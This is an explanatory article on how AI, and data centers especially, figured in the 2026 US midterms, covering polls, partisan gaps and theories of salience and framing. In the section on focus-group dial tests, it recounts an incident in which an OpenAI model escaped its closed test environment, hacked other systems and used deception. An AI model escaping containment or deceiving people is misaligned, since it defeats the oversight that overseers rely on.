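# AI as an election issue, and what partisan framing does to AI safety policy

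## What it means for AI to be an election issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the set of rules and programs governments use to influence how companies build AI systems and how people use them. For most of its short history, officials, companies and researchers worked it out among themselves while voters paid little attention. In the United States, that changed with the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. In midterms, held halfway through a president's four-year term, Americans elect the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, and many governors and state legislators. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) credited part of their success to anger over data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

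Voters agreed about data centers to a degree that is rare in American politics, but hardly any of them chose a candidate because of AI. On election day, residents of American towns and counties voted directly on data centers in 41 local ballot measures, and the side that wanted limits won all but one (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Yet when the Republican polling firm Cygnal looked at what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

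### Basic concepts

Salience is the weight a person gives an issue when deciding how to vote, which is different from their opinion on the issue. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cited a May Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. Voters can express that opinion on a ballot measure about data centers without weighing it against other issues, but in a Senate race they have to weigh it against prices, immigration and the president, and may well end up voting for a candidate who likes data centers.

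Salience is also harder to measure than opinion, because the result depends so much on the question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Both figures can be right, because a voter who can name only one issue will probably name prices, but may also call data centers a major factor when asked to rate several issues.

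An issue is politicized when it becomes a matter of public political argument, and it undergoes partisan polarization when the parties and their voters move to opposite sides of it. Data centers show that the first can happen without much of the second. On the panel that Mills covered, a campaign adviser said that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. The usual measure of polarization among voters is the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who hold a view.

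Newsweek rated each member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted members into critics, enthusiasts and a mixed group based on their statements and bills. It found that most Democrats favor stricter safeguards, while most Republicans would rather leave the industry alone. The results may differ partly because of method, since an average score and a count of who sponsors which bills can give different pictures of the same people. A claim that AI has become polarized needs to specify whether voters or lawmakers have moved apart, on which AI issue, and by what measure.

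Few voters have studied AI policy, and many rely on their party's position instead. A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about which side of an issue supporters should take. President Donald Trump gave an unusually blunt one in August 2026, when he wrote that the only reason communities could have to refuse data centers was a wish to end up "backwards and poor". CBS News reported that most self-identified Republicans in the exit polls still opposed a new data center in their area. Supporters can therefore reject a cue, though this one may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many more Republicans would have objected without it.

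Issue ownership is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). A climate advocacy group publicized the poll, so the exact margin deserves some caution. A party's reputation on an issue wins votes only among people who vote on that issue, so ownership helps little when few people do. Ownership can also spread from older issues to newer ones. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 American state legislators and studied AI bills that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022. They found that the parties cooperated early on but had less room to do so later, as AI became attached to subjects that one party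 already owned.

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some of its aspects, and so some remedies, seem the relevant ones. Describing a data center as a source of growth suggests giving it a tax break, while describing it as a burden on the power grid suggests charging its owner for the grid costs. Two frames for AI policy as a whole matter most below. The competitiveness frame presents AI policy as a contest between countries, in which the main danger is falling behind. The safety frame presents it as the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, including loss of control over them. A compulsory test before release is a delay in the first frame and a precaution in the second, though it may be both.

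Political scientists also distinguish valence issues, on which nearly everyone wants the same outcome and the parties compete over who can deliver it, from position issues, on which people want different things. Preventing AI systems from helping terrorists make a pathogen is a valence issue, but whether a federal agency should have the power to block the release of a new AI model is a position issue, even if the agency's purpose is to stop that same pathogen. Broad agreement on AI safety therefore may not last once legislators start drafting a bill. Jacobson and colleagues saw this happen in the states, where early consensus on "soft" measures gave way to disputes over stronger policy tools.

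### AI safety policy and the other AI issues

AI safety policy means rules and institutions meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Its usual target is the frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. The main instruments are these:

- tests for dangerous capabilities, before or after a model's release;
- published safety frameworks, in which a developer states which dangers it looks for and what it will do on finding them;
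- reports to the authorities when something goes seriously wrong;
- audits, in which outsiders check whether the developer keeps to its framework.

Some people want much more, including Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One. At the panel Mills covered, he called for product-liability rules and a dedicated federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before deployment.

Voters mostly encounter AI through a chatbot their child uses, a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video made with AI), talk of layoffs at work, a higher electricity bill, or a building site at the edge of town. State legislatures have mostly worked on everyday problems like these. They considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and 38 states enacted roughly 100 laws. Most of the effort went into how state agencies use AI and how to protect consumers, children and familiar legal rights,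 according to *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026). *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) sorts state bills into three groups: those that protect individuals, those that safeguard the information people rely on, and those that set up systemic governance. Laws on deepfakes fit most naturally in the second group, and rules for frontier models in the third.

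Parties can divide differently on each of these issues. On jobs, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties overwhelmingly wanted to speed up the adoption of AI, social democrats leaned the same way but had more worries, and only the radical left mainly called for regulation and restriction. This conventional left-right split is quite unlike the cross-party resistance to data centers in American towns. Even in 2026, less than 1% of the speeches were about AI and work.

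Public attention to one AI issue does not necessarily help another. A town's ban on data centers, for example, does not change how well AI models are tested. Late in the campaign, Republicans in Congress tried to address anger over data centers with the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to keep households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades. The bill failed, and it would not have affected the safety of AI systems if it had passed.

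Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI colored how people saw data centers. Cygnal's survey lends this some support: although respondents put AI last among their reasons for voting, they listed AI companies beside health insurers and drug companies as industries that deserved a crackdown. If Persily is right, a politician could turn part of the resentment of data centers into support for safety rules. Reason instead argued that voters worried above all that data centers would raise electricity prices, and that the anger over them fed a larger anger about the cost of living. If that is right, lower electricity bills would settle much of the anger without any safety rules.

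### Two rival predictions

What should happen to AI safety policy when voters do start to care? Political science offers two answers that point in opposite directions.

The quiet-politics prediction comes from Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist who studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2010) summarizes the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up." While an issue is obscure, politicians leave the details to committees of experts, many of whom are appointed or employed by firms. Because nobody outside is watching, politicians can defer to business without political consequences. Press coverage changes this because, as Culpepper (2021) explains in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, voters can influence a government only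 when it thinks they are paying attention, and they pay attention through the media.

AI safety seems to fit Culpepper's finding well, because the rules are technical and the companies know more about their models than any legislature does. Public opinion already favors regulation. More than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy, according to *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, a March 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. If the finding does apply to AI, legislators should move closer to that majority and further from the industry as the issue becomes more salient.

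Culpepper notes limits to this. The public has limited attention, so it can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. Public attention is also less effective when people follow news outlets that cover different stories. Companies can also win when an issue gets a lot of public attention. Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but defeated an inheritance tax by arguing that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. Framing AI policy as a matter of competitiveness might help AI companies in the same way.

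American companies can also fund super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a pro-AI network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. Its affiliated groups supported candidates of both parties. Chow judges that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories.

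The party-cue prediction assumes that once an issue is worth party leaders' time, they take a side, their supporters learn which side, and the other party gains a reason to resist. Because a president is also a party's most visible leader, a president's success helps that party's members and may hurt their opponents, whatever the bill contains. *Dividers, not uniters* (Lee, 2008) tested the congressional half of this argument on Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found the parties systematically further apart on the items that presidents championed, even after controlling for the content of the issue.

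A popular version is called "Secret Congress". The newsletter Slow Boring argued in 2021 that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't paying attention. One example was a $35 billion investment in clean-energy research, which became law under Trump without being labeled a climate bill. Primaries, in which a party's own voters choose its candidate, are part of the reason. A Republican may face a primary challenger for giving a Democratic president a high-profile victory, but not for voting for an obscure bill on water pipes.

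Brown Political Review's *The allure of hidden bipartisanship* objects that the causation could also run the other way, since uncontroversial bills may attract little attention. The infrastructure law of 2021 drew heavy coverage and still passed the Senate with votes from both parties. One case doesn't refute Lee's statistical result, which concerns how far apart the parties are, not whether any bill can pass, but it does count against the strong claim that attention prevents cooperation.

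AI offers a fairly clean test of the party-cue prediction, because the president acted on a question that Congress had already voted on. Congress had defeated a moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, according to Schneier on Security. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. The purpose was preemption, in which a federal measure stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. If Lee's mechanism applies to AI, the parties should be more divided over whether states may regulate it after the order than before.

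The two predictions conflict most over bills that majorities of both parties' voters already support. If Culpepper is right, publicity helps such a bill because legislators can no longer side with industry unnoticed. On the party-cue account, publicity may cause the bill to fail because one party would rather deny the other a win.

### How an issue leaves the experts' hands

Neither prediction explains why attention tends to arrive all at once. According to Reason, data centers were a practical non-issue as late as 2025. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed their theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain this pattern of long calm and sudden change. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) argue in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that a political system cannot debate every issue at once, so it leaves most of them to small communities of specialists who work in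 parallel and out of public view. When one interest dominates such a community, it holds what they call a policy monopoly. The monopoly depends on specific institutions and on a policy image, which is a simple and favorable idea of what the policy is for. As long as outsiders stay apathetic, policy changes only in small steps.

Policy changes when an issue's public image changes. American nuclear power had a policy monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, and the monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. After such a shift, people who had never taken an interest feel entitled to a say, and the issue moves up to Congress and the president, who can handle only a few issues at a time. Change then reinforces itself. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional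 hearings on it all rose together. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which came first, since each reinforced the others. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

The theory only partly fits AI. Jacobson and colleagues found that in 2019–2022 AI had no settled community of specialists, so there was no old monopoly to break. Advocates could attach an AI bill to insurance, education or whichever field offered the least partisan resistance. They lose some of that freedom as AI becomes a political field in its own right.

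Public attention to AI may not produce safety laws. Baumgartner and colleagues warn that an issue must reach the national agenda before major change can happen, but that reform often still fails at the decision stage, which is where party cues would do harm. Institutions created during a burst of attention tend to outlast it, even if they address the wrong problem. The American system also has many points of entry, so a campaign that fails in Washington can succeed in a state capital. A surge of attention to AI could therefore produce deadlock in Congress and new laws in the states, unless federal preemption blocks those laws.

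## How much AI matters to voters when they choose

Depending on the poll, AI or data centers mattered to between 1% and 57% of American voters in the November 2026 midterms. Most of that range comes from the wording of the question. Pollsters who ask which one issue mattered most get low single digits, while those who ask whether data centers influenced people's votes get between a third and a little over half. Neither question measures how many people voted differently because of the issue, which is the number campaigns care about most. Experiments can get closer to that number, but they have their own problems.

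### Why the polls disagree

The most familiar way to measure an issue's salience is to ask people about the country's problems. In May 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,271 people, "In your opinion, what is the most important problem facing the U.S. today?" Some pollsters let people answer in their own words and sort the answers afterwards, as The Economist/YouGov (2026) did with 1,381 registered voters in October. Others supply a list. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters picked the biggest issue facing the country, and then the second biggest, from 16 options in random order.

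These questions force a choice, as an election does, but they record only each voter's top issue, so an issue that every voter ranked second would score zero. In the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

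Polls can also count worries about AI under broader categories. Ipsos groups the economy and unemployment together, and people who fear losing a job to AI probably choose that category. Someone who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill may well answer "inflation". The 3% who named AI data centers in NBC's October poll are therefore those who ranked the issue first and also thought of it under that name.

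Pollsters can also ask people to name the one issue that matters most to their vote, rather than to the country. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a national survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling company TrueDot.ai, dated October 29. In it, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th out of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the survey and has reason to welcome a low number, because it depends on data centers. But NBC's pollsters also got 3% with a different question, so the sponsor probably doesn't explain the result. Cygnal's 1% is also this type of figure. The company's founder, Brent Buchanan, described it as the share of people for whom AI was "what drove their vote".

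Pollsters also ask a looser question, about what the government should work on. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report for the polling project Navigator Research, found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December. The cost of living and jobs were still far ahead. In TrueDot's survey, 10% thought Washington should prioritize data centers in 2027, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery costs. These shares are higher than 3% partly because people can want the government to deal with a problem without choosing a candidate over it.

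Exit pollsters ask voters to rate issues one at a time, so a voter can rate many of them highly. In NBC's exit poll, 23% called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56%. Similarly, about one in four voters in the AP Voter Poll called AI data centers "crucial". In NBC's poll, four other issues had higher combined totals, with government corruption at 90%, the cost of living at 89%, the war in Iran at 74% and immigration enforcement at 73%. The five figures add up to 382%, which means the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major.

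An experiment in TrueDot's survey shows how much this kind of question inflates the answer. The pollsters randomly split their sample in half. They asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only of people who said yes. Only 33% of this half reported any influence. Lundry concludes that many people will give an issue some credit when asked how much it mattered, but that many of them will say it didn't matter if given the chance. This suggests that the exit polls' "over half" could include many voters who would have said no to a yes-or-no question.

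The table puts the 2026 figures in order of size.

| Poll | What it measured | Who answered, and when | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | What drove the person's vote | Voters, after the election | 1% AI | Mills |
| NBC News | Most important issue facing the country | Voters, October | 3% AI data centers | Reason |
| TrueDot | Most important issue in the person's vote, from 15 | 1,952 registered voters, October 29 | 3% data centers | Lundry |
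| Navigator | Policy priorities | Americans, September | 16% AI | Boudreau |
| AP Voter Poll | Importance of AI data centers to the vote | About 80,000 voters, at the election | About 25% "crucial" | Lundry |
| TrueDot, yes-or-no question first | Whether candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote | Half of the same sample | 33% yes | Lundry |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | Voters, at the election | 56% "crucial" or "major" | Lundry |
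| TrueDot, direct question | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote | Half of the same sample | 57% "a lot" or "some" | Lundry |

All of these can be true of the same electorate. A voter who puts prices first but calls data centers a major factor is in the 56% but not the 3%. If she then votes for the Democrat, as she has for twenty years, data centers did not change her vote.

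The labels also differ. Buchanan spoke of AI, TrueDot asked about data centers, and accounts of the exit polls differ on whether the label was "AI and data centers" or "AI data centers". None of these questions isolates AI safety. A voter who wanted tests for dangerous capabilities could only express that as an opinion about AI in general or about data centers. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 15% chose harms from AI, behind the 23% who chose higher electricity bills. So concern about data centers overstates how many people had AI itself in mind.

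### What a few percent can do to a result

Suppose that data centers decide the votes of 3% of the electorate. If those people would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates, they would have added nothing to either one's lead. If the issue makes them split 70 to 30 instead, the favored candidate gains a lead of 40% among 3% of voters, which moves the overall margin by 1.2 percentage points. In general:

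change in margin = 2 × s × (p₁ − p₀)

Here s is the share of voters who decide on the issue, p₁ is the share of them who vote for the candidate it favors, and p₀ is the share of them who would have voted for that candidate anyway. In the example, the margin moves by 2 × 0.03 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.012, or 1.2 points. With Cygnal's 1% in place of 3%, it moves by 0.4 points.

Exit polls can't measure p₀, which is how these voters leaned before data centers came up. If they already leaned 65 to 35 toward the candidate, the issue would add only 0.3 points. In Ohio's Senate race, voters who opposed a data center in their community backed the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, according to the CBS News (2026) exit poll. But Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers, so many of these voters would have chosen Brown anyway.

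A 70–30 split may also be too high. The Hart Research poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers in battleground districts suggests a split closer to 60–40, which would be worth about 0.6 points. The group that released the poll said neither party had held an advantage on the issue in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS.

A shift of about one point can decide a nearly tied race, and a few such races can decide the majority in a closely divided House or Senate. It would not have changed the result in Ohio, where Brown won by about five points. If the voters who based their choice on data centers split 70–30, they would have had to make up 12.5% of Ohio's voters to account for that whole margin.

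National figures may also hide large local differences. A national 3% could mean 3% in every district, or 15% in a fifth of the districts and none elsewhere. These voters would decide many more races under the second pattern, which is at least plausible for an issue that depends on where companies want to build. A small group could also matter in primaries, where the candidates share a party label and voters have to choose on some other basis.

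The exit-poll figures are consistent with much larger effects but do not establish any. Suppose a tenth of the 23% who called AI and data centers crucial, or 2.3% of voters, had switched from the Republican to the Democrat. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by 4.6 points, about as much as Brown's lead. The figures are also consistent with none of them having switched. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to change what voters know about a candidate and see whether their choices change.

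### Varying a candidate's position

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tried this in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that works on family policy. They combined a national sample with larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Each respondent heard about one candidate for Congress in their own district. The researchers chose at random whether the candidate was a Democrat or a Republican, and which of three positions the candidate held:

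- making AI companies liable for harms to children;
- limiting the power of states to regulate AI, which is to say preemption;
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centers.

Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Each position's score is the percentage who said "more likely" minus the percentage who said "less likely".

Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, especially among their own party's voters. Democratic-leaning voters strongly opposed candidates who favored preemption or faster permits, while Republican-leaning voters nationally were close to neutral on both. Republican-leaning voters were more negative in the six states with larger samples, and those in Michigan and Louisiana were especially willing to turn against a candidate who supported preemption.

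Toscano and Stone then sorted the states into three groups by Trump's share of the 2024 vote: the top 17, the middle 17, and the bottom 16 plus the District of Columbia. Republican candidates who supported preemption faced a large penalty among voters of both parties in the most Republican states. They faced none in the other two groups, and Republican voters in the most Democratic states preferred them. One explanation is that preemption takes power away from the state legislature, which Republicans control in Louisiana and Democrats control in California.

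If this pattern is real, AI politics does not follow party lines neatly. A Republican in a safe seat worries more about losing a primary than about losing to a Democrat, and the voters who disliked preemption most decide those primaries.

These findings warrant caution. The institute has repeatedly and publicly opposed preemption, so it had reason to hope for its main finding. However, Toscano and Stone tried to word the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey was biased in favor of the AI industry. The researchers sorted states into three groups after noticing that Republicans in their focus states differed from Republicans elsewhere, so the comparison is more a lead to investigate than a test of a prediction. The subsamples are also small. Three positions, two candidate parties, three groups of states and two camps of voters make 36 combinations, with about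 170 people in each on average. At that size, sampling error alone can move a score by around ten points in either direction.

The bigger weakness is that the experiment relied on respondents' own reports of whether a position made them more likely to vote for a candidate. Toscano and Stone themselves say that reports of shifting votes should be taken "with a grain of salt", although they regard the comparison between positions as causal because they assigned the positions at random. Random assignment does make the groups comparable, but respondents can say they are "more likely to vote for" a candidate just to show that they like the position, and a loyal Republican who becomes more likely to vote Republican adds no votes. Respondents also had no opponent to compare the candidate with, and learned nothing about the candidate's views on prices or immigration. Like the exit polls' factor question,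 the question is flawed because it presents one issue on its own. A stricter experiment would describe two candidates in full and make respondents choose between them.

The results therefore rank positions by popularity better than they predict votes. The Institute for Family Studies' own summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, calls a pro-AI platform "a political loser" for Republicans, especially in red states. That is too strong, because voters were close to neutral nationally. The survey is also from January, when faster permits for power plants had very modest effects at most among Republicans in red states. Toscano and Stone expected this to change if data centers began to push up energy bills.

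The rest of the survey helps explain why positions on AI could be popular without deciding many votes. Most voters (71%) saw AI as "concerning" or "a big threat". Large majorities also wanted major fines for companies whose systems caused the severe harms that AI safety policy is about, such as giving instructions to a terrorist (70%) or going rogue and shutting down a power plant (69%). But when parents said what worried them about their children's future, 38% chose AI's effect on job prospects, behind health (51%), crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%). And 47% of voters were not worried at all about losing their own job to AI within two years.

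### What happens when politicians talk about AI

Salience can change during a campaign, and politicians try to change it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on whether politicians can change the salience of AI. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plans in a public registry beforehand. They surveyed 11,418 people (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy) from October 10 to November 4, 2024, just before the US presidential election.

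People knew little about AI, but most wanted politicians to act on it. In the control group, which read no political message, only 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, and two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the same group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it. Battiston and colleagues see this as unmet demand, because the main parties in all three countries rarely mentioned the subject on social media or in their platforms.

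The other respondents each read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Everyone had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and chose whether to support an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on Change.org.

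The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

The statements moved opinion in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to sign a petition, and two made them less willing. The optimistic statement reduced support mainly for the pessimistic petition (by 2.3 points), and the balanced statement reduced it mainly for the optimistic petition (by 3.4 points). Among people who still wanted to sign a petition, both statements increased the share who chose the balanced one.

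The statements changed people's views but left them less ready to act. They mostly worked on people who disagreed with them, whereas campaigns usually mobilize people by making supporters surer of what they already believe. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention among pessimists, while the pessimistic and balanced ones raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. People who leaned one way became less certain, and some moved to the balanced petition or signed nothing. The fall in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear view of AI and jobs beforehand. For them, a politician's speech may have been the first sign that the issue was complicated.

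Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians had good reason to stay quiet about AI, because a party that raised the issue would shift opinion without gaining activists and would move voters toward the middle instead of toward itself. Of the two rival predictions about public attention, Culpepper's depends on politicians expecting voters to act, but the messages produced agreement without action. The messages also brought people's views closer together, whereas the party-cue argument depends on messages driving them apart. However, the fictitious politician had no party, so the experiment shows how people respond to arguments about AI before they know which side their own party is on. For much of AI policy in the United States, that is no longer the case.

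The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is broader than its results. The pessimistic message, now the more common one in American politics, did not reduce willingness to sign a petition. Among respondents over 65, it increased willingness to sign by 6.7 points and support for the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. The second estimate is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers compared many subgroups. Older people also vote at high rates, so this exception matters to anyone planning a campaign.

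The estimates also varied by country. In the United States, the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by 5.1 points. The declines in Germany and Italy were smaller and not statistically significant in either country alone, though the countries did not differ significantly overall. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but had no clear effect in Germany.

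Willingness to sign is also only a rough measure of political action. Almost 43% of the full sample said they would sign, but about 3% did so on the website. The researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read, so the effect on actual signing is unknown. The change in opinion did not last either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. The experiment did not test the effect of repeating a message for months, as a campaign does.

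The late 2024 finding about opinion is probably still useful after the 2026 midterms, since concern about jobs remains widespread and few people know who will gain or lose. The finding about mobilization is much less secure, because it depended on people without a clear view, and there are probably fewer of them now. According to Boudreau, Americans' opinion of AI fell dramatically between December 2025 and September 2026, while AI's importance as a policy priority more than doubled. The premise that parties avoid the subject is also out of date.

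The kind of issue has changed as well. Battiston and colleagues asked about the future of work, where the harm is uncertain and it is hard to say what a signature would achieve. A data center, by contrast, has a specific location. Lundry recounts that residents of Wilmington, Ohio, collected enough signatures to force a vote on four rezonings that the city council had approved for data centers. About 80% of voters overturned each one, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart months earlier. People will evidently sign petitions about AI when the target is specific and local and their signature can stop something. AI safety policy currently looks more like the future of work than like a rezoning, because the harms it addresses are mostly in the future and no town can vote on them.

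A small qualitative study suggests what might make those harms feel more real. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like.

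Participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included Energy Department tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. It was harder to convince them that catastrophe was possible. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

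In the second round, Engagious dropped the executives and instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives now grudgingly accepted regulation, though they still preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of those men favored a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules competently.

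The sessions had no control group, and the second script also differed from the first in other ways, such as acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the difference in response. Engagious was also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules and treated the pro-AI script as the opposition's. Above all, participants listened because they were asked to. Most of them hadn't known that an AI system had broken out of its test environment and hacked other systems until a moderator played them a script about it.

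## How far Republicans and Democrats differ on AI

Majorities of both parties say the government does too little to regulate AI. But Democrats now trust the government much less than Republicans do to regulate AI well, and they have a lower opinion of most AI companies. How far the parties differ therefore depends on the poll question, and the gaps on different questions have changed differently over time.

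### Concern about AI

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew (2025). The gap had disappeared by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then to 51%, while the Republican share had fallen nine points since 2023.

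This shift does not show up in the national total, which was 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025, because the two parties' movements nearly canceled out. The total was 52% again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), but that stability is little evidence of whether the parties have moved apart since 2025. The earliest figures also need some caution because the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, a description that Pew later dropped, according to the question sheet released with the June survey (Pew Research Center, 2026).

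Other pollsters' figures from 2026 suggest that Democrats have become the more worried party. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI in October. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a gap twice as large in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". The YouGov figures count only people with strong worries, which may be why the gap is larger. Neither pollster repeated Pew's question, so some of the apparent change since 2025 could come from the wording.

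The parties are closer on the pace of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes bipartisan concern about it in a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. Sixty-four percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

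Republicans and Democrats differ more on jobs. Among employed people, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 citizens from February 17 to March 20. Age probably accounts for only a small part of the party difference. Axios (2026) suggests that it explains part of the Democrats' growing skepticism, since younger voters lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs. Pew found that concern among adults under 30 rose from 47% in 2025 to 55% in 2026, but it was still higher among people aged 65 and over, at 59%.

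### Support for regulation

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, but the Republican majorities are smaller. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported shares of 86% for Democrats and 68% for Republicans from a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 people. Navigator's October poll asked whether people wanted more regulation or less, and 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more. The partisan gap was 24 points in the Annenberg survey, 18 in the USC survey and 13 in Navigator's poll.

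Those three numbers come from different samples and partly different questions, so they can't establish whether the gap narrowed over the year. But they are evidence against the idea that the campaign turned Republican voters against regulation, because Republican support was higher in both October polls than in the spring. Support for more regulation also rose among the public as a whole in Navigator's own polls, from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October.

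Views on regulation also differ more by party than by experience with AI. In the California survey, 73% of people who used AI every day said the government was doing too little, as did 76% of those who never used it. Even among people who told Navigator they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

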